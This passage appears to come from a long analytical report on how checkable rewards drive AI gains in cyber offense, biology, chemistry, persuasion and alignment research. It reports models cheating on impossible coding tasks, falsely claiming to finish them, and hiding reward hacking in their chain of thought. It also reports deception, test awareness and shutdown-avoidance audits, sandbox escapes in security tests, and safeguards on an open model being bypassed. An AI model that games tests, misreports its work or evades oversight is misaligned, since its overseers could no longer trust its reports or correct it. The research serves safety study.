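| DeepSWE | Do ordinary software work | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

The gains are large, but they can't be attributed entirely to the security training, because the models also received a lot of other new training. Xiaomi corrected faulty environments in CyberGym, so its scores there may not be comparable with other developers'.

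Flash and Pro did equally well at triggering known flaws, the task they had practised. On complete exploits, Pro scored three times as high as Flash, and both were behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.3. Practising one checkable security task doesn't seem to be enough to master the next, even when the next can be checked equally well.

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had, and released it two days later. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating.

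A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of the security flaws used in the test. OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the training data's cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, and OpenAI reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws in the process. The newer flaws may be harder, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how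 much the model had memorized.

Other tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
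| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra two real targets, a web browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

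Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, since the targets differed and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two such successes in any detail, so whether Astra meets the condition is a matter of judgement.

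Some of Irregular's other results fit the order we would expect from verifiability. On a set of 22 short challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% for finding and exploiting flaws and 52% for evading defences. On the longer CyScenarioBench attacks, it averaged 59%, up from 27% for Sol. These sets are small and may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Models are also improving quickly at long attacks, even though these are harder to practise.

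The rating requires stronger protections, both while OpenAI develops a model and when it releases one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to add them, and initially limited its most advanced security features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported. The rating doesn't mean that Astra can break into anything, or that anyone has caused severe harm with it. A model can meet the first condition without facing a live defender, so the rating is also weak evidence of how Astra would do in a long operation against an alert security team.

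### Security training or general coding skill?

Developers have said little about where these abilities came from. In August OpenAI described advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. Its launch announcement attributes Astra's progress to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not separate their effects. The system card describes reinforcement learning in general terms and does not mention security tasks.

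General coding skill should help a model find security flaws. The work involves reading unfamiliar code, running it, forming a theory about what it does and testing that theory, all of which a model practises when it fixes ordinary bugs. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. This shows that users don't need a specialised security model to find such flaws, though Anthropic may still have included security tasks in the training.

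Xiaomi's results fit both explanations, because its models had explicit security training but their scores on ordinary software work also rose sharply. Pretraining probably contributes too, since Astra could recall an old flaw when it failed to exploit the one it was working on. A developer could measure the effect of security training by training two copies of a model in the same way, except for leaving the security tasks out of one.

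How models learned to hack affects how strongly hacking supports the view that verifiability sets the order of gains. If they learned mainly by practising hacking, the reliable checks available for hacking tasks explain the rapid progress. If the skill came mainly from ordinary programming, hacking is an example of transfer, and the checks on code mattered most. Developers who want to limit hacking ability would then find this harder, because removing security tasks from training would remove only part of the ability.

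### The defender's checks

Defenders can use many of the same checks. If an input crashes a program, a defender can repair the program and run the input again to see whether it still causes a crash. Some defensive analysis can also be checked. *Minerva* (2026) describes RLVR on threat intelligence, in which a program compares a model's labels for attackers' methods and software weaknesses with the correct labels.

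But an attacker and a defender need to establish different things. If *B*(*x*) means that input *x* breaks the program, then

$$\text{attacker's claim: } \exists x\; B(x) \qquad\qquad \text{defender's claim: } \forall x\; \neg B(x)$$

An attacker claims that at least one input breaks the program, and a single successful run is enough to show it. A defender claims that no input does. Ordinary testing can almost never establish this, because the number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, and a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid.

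People have rarely written such proofs for software because the work is slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work unusually well. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, so mistakes waste computation but don't produce a false guarantee.

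In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this could work on a large scale. As Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. The process had three steps:

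1. Software converted an existing fuzz test into a precise statement that the program never crashes on any input below a certain size.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, based on the compiled program that a processor would run.
3. The proof checker Rocq checked the proof.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. A failed proof attempt can therefore be useful, because the cause may be a real flaw.

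The guarantees fall short of showing that these libraries are secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specific ways into the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A program that never crashes can still have a logic bug, and a model can prove that the program follows a rule only after somebody has written that rule down.

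Flaws can also lie in what the proof takes for granted. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude tested a program that came with proofs written in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the application's own code had no memory errors. The testing did find two bugs, both in parts the proofs did not cover, and one was in the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

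### Finding the flaws and installing the fixes

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable flaws and the defender has a 95% chance of fixing each one in time. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one flaw remains. To bring that below 10%, the defender would need about a 99.5% chance of fixing each flaw. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the attacker still has to find a remaining flaw and may need several for a serious attack.

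AI makes finding flaws much easier, but people still do much of the work that follows. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected users, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. By Anthropic's initial update, reviewers had assessed 1,752 and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. About 4,450 had not yet been carefully assessed.

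After a flaw is confirmed, the software's maintainers still have to fix it. Anthropic (2026) describes a process in which outside security firms help check each finding and privately notify the maintainers, who have time to prepare a repair before the details become public. Organisations that use the software then have to install the repaired version, which some can't do quickly because an update may break something else or require them to shut down an important system.

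A published fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench similarly gives the model a description of the flaw and the fix, then asks it to attack the old version. As models get better at this, organisations have less time to install a fix safely.

Proofs bring the same adoption problem, because a proof about a repaired library doesn't protect someone still running an older version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small, widely used programs and making concrete plans to get the verified code adopted.

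Developers can give defenders a head start by limiting who may use a new model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete exploits on its own. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Defenders can download it too, but any organisation that had not installed fixes for the earlier flaws by then had lost its head start.

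## Where biological and chemical weapons work and persuasion sit

A trainer can restore a test machine from a saved copy, but can't do the same with living cells. When an experiment on cells fails, someone has to prepare fresh material and may wait weeks for another result. But a lot of biology and chemistry is done on paper or on a computer, where checks are much quicker, and models are already very good at some of it. Testing persuasion takes only minutes, but the result has to come from a person.

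The evidence on whether a model can help with a biological or chemical weapon comes from harmless science that uses similar skills and from safety tests that use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, because no responsible developer would test a model by having it make a weapon.

### Four kinds of biological and chemical task

| Task | Who or what scores it | Main weakness of the score |
|---|---|---|
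| Answering expert questions | A program with an answer key | Knowing the answer isn't the same as doing the work |
| Troubleshooting described experiments | A key or rubric that experts write for each case | Slow to prepare, and experts may disagree |
| Designing molecules | A predictive model that estimates the desired property | The estimate can be wrong, and training can exploit the errors |
| Getting a physical result | An actual experiment | Slow, costly and noisy |

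A real project usually needs several of these, so a model can outperform experts on one part and be little help with another.

### Expert questions and troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used safety test, asks about practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. A random guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so lucky guesses add little noise to the scores.

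The questions are hard even for specialists. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each one and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They scored 21.1% on the questions that don't require an image (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026).

METR estimates that the 279-question test cost about $400,000 to create, or roughly $1,400 per question. Expert questions are as easy to grade as competition mathematics problems, but good ones are much scarcer.

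Many of the questions concern troubleshooting, but they include a list of possible explanations, which a researcher with a failed experiment doesn't have. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday laboratory work also involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Anyone who describes an experiment in words has already decided which details matter.

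In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to the real job, using 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave the agents the records that existed at the time and asked what to do next. Each decision had a rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The laboratory's choice may not have been the best one, however, and an agent with a better idea would lose marks.

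Scoring predictions against real results avoids that problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. The experiments are already finished, so scoring is immediate. But on 21 independent yes-or-no questions, the score of a model that is right 70% of the time would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the test could easily rank two similar models in the wrong order.

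### Molecules scored by a predictor

Many answers in chemistry can be checked automatically. A program can confirm that a proposed molecule has the right formula, and a predictive model can estimate how well it would dissolve in water. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of check to train ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 problems.

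| Verifier | Share of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | About two-thirds | Propose a molecule with a given formula |
| Predictive model plus other checks | Just over a quarter | Alter a molecule so that it dissolves better |
| Answer key from measurements | Less than 3% | Choose which molecule has a certain property |

DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of these categories, too few for GRPO to work well from the start. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of chemical reasoning.

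ether0 had the highest accuracy on every category of open-answer problem, ahead of the leading general models of the time. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. These questions covered properties that no predictor could estimate accurately, so the researchers had to rely on existing measurements. The results fit the view that AI improves first where answers are easiest to verify, since ether0 did best where a program could score any answer. But ether0 also had far fewer multiple-choice problems to train on, and Narayanan and colleagues think this contributed.

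Some of ether0's answers passed the verifier but contained chemical features that the researchers considered undesirable. They filtered these answers out partway through training and later added a bonus for better molecules. Developers have the same problem with judge models, except that here the judge is a program or a predictor of chemical properties.

Biologists have fewer exact checks, so predictors are more tempting to use. *rbio1* describes training a reasoning model with predictive models of biology as "soft" verifiers in place of experiments. One type of training question is whether two genes are likely to be active together. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that soft verifiers could teach the model false biology, but reports that the trained model beat ordinary language models on several kinds of prediction.

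Even an accurate predictor can approve mostly bad designs if good ones are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's designs would work, and a predictor classifies 90% of good designs and 90% of bad designs correctly. Out of 10,000 designs, it approves 90 of the 100 good ones and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only about 8% of the approved designs would work. If the predictor also supplies the reward, the model may learn to produce more of the bad designs the predictor approves.

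Laboratory tests of protein designs show how large the gap can be. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that small proteins designed by its models could attach to five chosen targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and selected candidates for testing. Of the 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had achieved 19% in separate experiments. When OpenAI's models only had to rewrite parts of existing antibodies, 66% to 70% of the results could attach. An 11% success rate is still useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates, but it means that most of the designs selected by computer failed in the laboratory.

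### Getting a physical result

Models can already direct some physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, and the scripts produced the intended result in three physical experiments. But robots follow scripts exactly, while a beginner working by hand can make many mistakes that the instructions don't cover.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble work someone could misuse. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The others had only the ordinary internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the procedures, and had to work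 out which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

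AI made a much bigger difference when the work could be done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so many participants weren't using them as well as they could have.

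For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the laboratory trial's results. METR reports that the outcome surprised most of them and that several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that this was only part of the explanation. It examined the notebooks and AI conversations of the 60 people in the AI group who attempted one task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right inputs and method, and the models often gave them bad advice. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong inputs and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%)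 succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60.

About half the participants therefore failed at a step that a program could have checked. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a similar trial today might find that AI helps more. The 41% may be too optimistic a forecast, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

A trial like this would be far too slow and expensive to use as a source of reward. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. At about $12,400 per participant, a training step with 512 attempts would cost more than $6 million and take eight weeks. Larger trials would be cheaper per person because most of the costs are fixed, but they wouldn't be any faster.

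### Why knowledge can arrive early

Biological ability could still arrive early, because much of it is knowledge that models absorb in pretraining. Researchers have already done experiments that took years, and papers and textbooks record the results, including many accounts of what goes wrong and why. RLVR on mathematics and code may help a model use this knowledge, even if no one builds a verifier for biology.

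This would explain why o3 could outscore virologists before developers had a practical way to reward laboratory success. It also fits the *LabBench* result, where hints drew out knowledge that the agents had failed to apply. But neither result settles the matter, because expert questions have answer keys, and developers, who disclose little about what they train on, could have trained on similar questions.

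If most of the ability comes from pretraining, improvements should be uneven once a model has learned what is in the literature. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model remained highly capable on biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. This result supports the idea only weakly, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and models have less room to improve on tests where they already do well.

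A model may therefore give dangerous advice long before it can reliably get results in a laboratory. The participants in the 2025 trial were beginners who struggled with basic steps, but someone with laboratory experience might need only the advice. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, partly because success at original research is harder to define.

### What automated laboratories would change

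An automated laboratory could make it practical to use physical results as a reward for some tasks. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments from written requests and run the equipment. In one demonstration, it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. None of the demonstrations involved living cells or animals.

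Robots would help mainly by letting a laboratory run more experiments, but even at 1,000 a day, it would need about 15 years to score the 5.3 million attempts in a training run like DeepSeek's. Robots would also reduce the noise from clumsy handling, but they can't make cells grow faster.

Developers could get more from such a laboratory by using it to improve a predictor that scores every attempt. The laboratory would test a small sample, especially designs with suspiciously high scores, and each result would help correct the predictor before the model learned to exploit its mistakes. This should work best where experiments are short and results are easy to measure, as with many chemical properties. It would help less with biological processes that take weeks.

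Turner points out that automation can also reduce the practical skill needed to run an experiment, which helps legitimate researchers but lowers a barrier to misuse. The AutoDNA study doesn't show that a novice could use an automated system for dangerous work.

### Using a change of opinion as a reward

A trainer can measure persuasion directly by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a model. The change in their answers can serve as the reward. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

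The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so with enough volunteers a training step could finish sooner than many software tests. But a run of 10,400 steps with 512 conversations each would take participants about 800,000 hours. The trainer also can't restore a participant's original opinion and try again, so each attempt needs a new person or at least a new issue. A company with millions of users could more easily collect other signals, such as whether people accept a recommendation, but these wouldn't necessarily show that anyone had changed their mind.

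The reward is also very noisy, because people differ in how easily they change their minds and don't always answer consistently. Suppose one version of a model shifts opinions by 2.3 points more than another on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. If each version talks to one person, the better version produces the larger change only 53% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to one point would take about 800 people per version.

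Like hacking, persuasion has some outcomes that are much harder to check than others. A survey answer is available immediately, but lasting change takes longer to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, and a trainer who wanted to reward change that lasted that long would have to wait a month for each score. Influence on an election is even harder to measure, because ballots are secret, many other things affect the result, and nobody can rerun the vote. It is also unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

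### What training added and what it cost

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion, so that they wouldn't need a person for every attempt. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it scored as most convincing. This method doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so it is milder than reinforcement learning, but a developer could use the same reward for either.

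The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations. The first two rows of the table show how these methods affected two Llama models, and the third compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after pretraining.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
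| Model imitates successful conversations | +0.26 points, not statistically significant | +4.89 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o replaces August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone without the resources to train a leading model could therefore still make a persuasive one. The reward model added much less to the leading models, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers estimated that pretraining with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

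The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Their claims were also more often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A reward for changing opinions gives a model no reason to avoid false claims unless they make it less convincing.

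False claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell further, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. So a developer might be able to reward accuracy as well as persuasion without making a model much less persuasive. Accuracy is also easier to check than a change of opinion. An AI model with web search rated the claims in these experiments, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

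## Where alignment research sits

Some alignment research is easy to verify. An agent trying to make a model less deceptive can train the model, run a test and see whether the score improved. But a developer may have no conclusive test of whether a new model is safe to release.

AI may therefore speed up alignment research less than it speeds up capabilities research. If the difference is large, developers could build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

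### Carlsmith's three kinds of work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- improving a number: researchers have a precise measure, such as how well a model predicts text, and try to improve it
- normal science: researchers run experiments and test their explanations against new results, or check each other's mathematics
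- conceptual research: no experiment or proof is available to decide the matter, so people can only think and argue about it

Capabilities research has many useful metrics, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model cheats on a task or flatters a user by agreeing with a false belief. But Carlsmith regards a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its chain of thought and found that this hid the reward hacking without removing it.

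Carlsmith thinks people who experiment on AI models have big advantages over biologists, because they can look inside the model and don't have to wait for anything to grow. Their experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities research. This last advantage would disappear if the problem came from pretraining, because testing different ways to pretrain a model takes a lot of computing power.

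Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include philosophy and predictions about the far future. In alignment, they include the early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and proposals for supervising such systems that nobody could yet test. The category depends on what checks are available, not on how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made predictions that physicists could test. Research can also change category, as some early theories about deceptive AI did when models became capable enough to test them on.

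Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual alignment research, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. He doesn't rule out that this work will be easier for AI than experimental work, since there are no experiments to wait for, and in 2025 he thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### Five alignment tasks

| Task | Kind of work | What can score it | Main weakness of the score |
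|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about a way to supervise AI | Normal science | A proof checker | The theorem's assumptions may not hold for real models |
| Finding a fault that someone planted in a model | Normal science | A record of what the person planted | Faults that arise naturally may look different |
| Improving a measure of oversight | Improving a number | A program with hidden answers | Agents may exploit quirks of the data |
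| Judging whether a test result will hold for a stronger model | Conceptual, until the stronger model exists | Expert opinion | The stronger model may behave in ways no expert has seen |
| Combining evidence into an overall safety judgement | Partly conceptual | Expert opinion | Experts may share a mistaken assumption |

A planted fault, like the secret string on a hacker's test machine, is known to whoever planted it, so a program can often score an attempt to find it, even if the search is difficult. Carlsmith mentions a 2025 study of this kind that examined whether auditing methods could detect hidden objectives in language models.

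Researchers can partly check predictions about stronger models. If they can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the easier level and see whether it does well on the harder one. This gives some evidence about a third level that they can't grade. They still have to judge whether the pattern will continue at that level, which becomes harder as the gap between it and the graded levels widens.

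### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and hidden errors

The pessimistic case is that whether a powerful model is safe depends on the tasks in the last two rows, and that people are bad at judging them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, with each generation helping to gather evidence about whether the next is safe. This evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The researchers argue that the plan could go disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

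Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for doing so. They also put ordinary writing in this group, because people's ratings of it are reliable enough to train on. They therefore don't take good writing by AI models as evidence that training on checkable tasks will generalize to the difficult parts of alignment.

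Their main concern is fuzzy tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers tend to make the same mistake, adding more reviewers doesn't help, and a model trained on their ratings learns to produce work that they mistakenly rate highly. Their example of experts sharing a mistake is that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light.

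The aether also shows how science corrects itself. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and nobody was harmed by the delay. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually recovers from bad judgement this way, but they doubt that alignment research can rely on it, because a developer who trusts an overly optimistic assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

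The paper gives several reasons why errors in AI research could be harder to catch when AI does the work than when humans do. One is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, and reviewers would spot 80 of them. If training eliminates 90% of those 80, 28 errors remain, and reviewers catch only 8 of them. The research is better than before, but a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that a particular claim is right. The number of hidden errors stays at 20 in this example, but it would grow if training also made errors more convincing, or if agents produced much more research.

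AI can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Reviewers with a huge amount of AI research to read may rush. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. But the developers detected these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The prediction that future errors will escape careful review rests mostly on argument.

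### Evidence with a shared assumption

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, so they all fail if that theory is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one, provided the shared theory is true. If the theory is false, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Let *n* be the number of papers and *q* the probability that the theory is false. Together, the papers multiply the odds that the model is safe by

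$$\frac{1}{(1-q)\,2^{-n}+q}$$

If the theory is certainly true, ten papers that each double the odds that the model isn't scheming multiply those odds by 1,024. Someone who started with a 20% suspicion of scheming would end with about 0.02%. With a 10% chance that the theory is false, the same papers multiply the odds by only 9.9, and the suspicion falls to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times the earlier result. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change this, because the multiplier can never exceed 10. One equally strong paper that didn't depend on the theory would roughly halve the remaining suspicion.

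An assessor can do this calculation after identifying the shared assumption and estimating how likely it is to be false. But the papers may share several assumptions, including some that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from the methods safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though someone still has to judge what to include.

### When the direct test is too dangerous

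Charlie Griffin, a colleague of Bowkis at the institute, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) why better checks may be hard to build. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict what it does in a person.

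Capabilities research usually avoids this problem. Even when it's hard to say whether a research idea is good, a company can try it and see whether the resulting model does better on benchmarks. In principle, a company could even judge a document about its culture by the effect on profits. Griffin claims only that collecting this kind of feedback is usually safe, not that more capable AI is safe.

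The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligent AI would be to build the AI, release it and see whether it caused a catastrophe, but nobody could learn from that test and try again. Researchers therefore have to use indirect measures. Griffin is wary of those too, because rewarding agents for work that looks good to human evaluators may not produce good work.

This argument is stronger for future systems than for present ones. Developers already get direct feedback about weaker models, which misbehave in tests and in ordinary use without causing a catastrophe. If alignment problems develop gradually as models improve, lessons from one generation should help with the next. The danger is greatest if a problem appears suddenly, for example when a model first becomes able to recognise tests and behave well only during them. For Griffin, a central open question is whether researchers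 can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct.

Griffin also contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so these are two parts of one argument and shouldn't count as independent support.

### Leike's optimistic case

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he recalls being nervous in early 2025. At the time, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 were deceptive at record rates.

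Later models did much better on automated auditing, which Leike considers the best available measure of alignment. An auditing agent puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate judge model scores the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike reports that fairly simple changes to the training data and rewards reduced one kind of harmful behaviour almost to zero.

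A model could get a good score because it recognises the test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. But he calls the measure very imperfect, and it depends on a judge model, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

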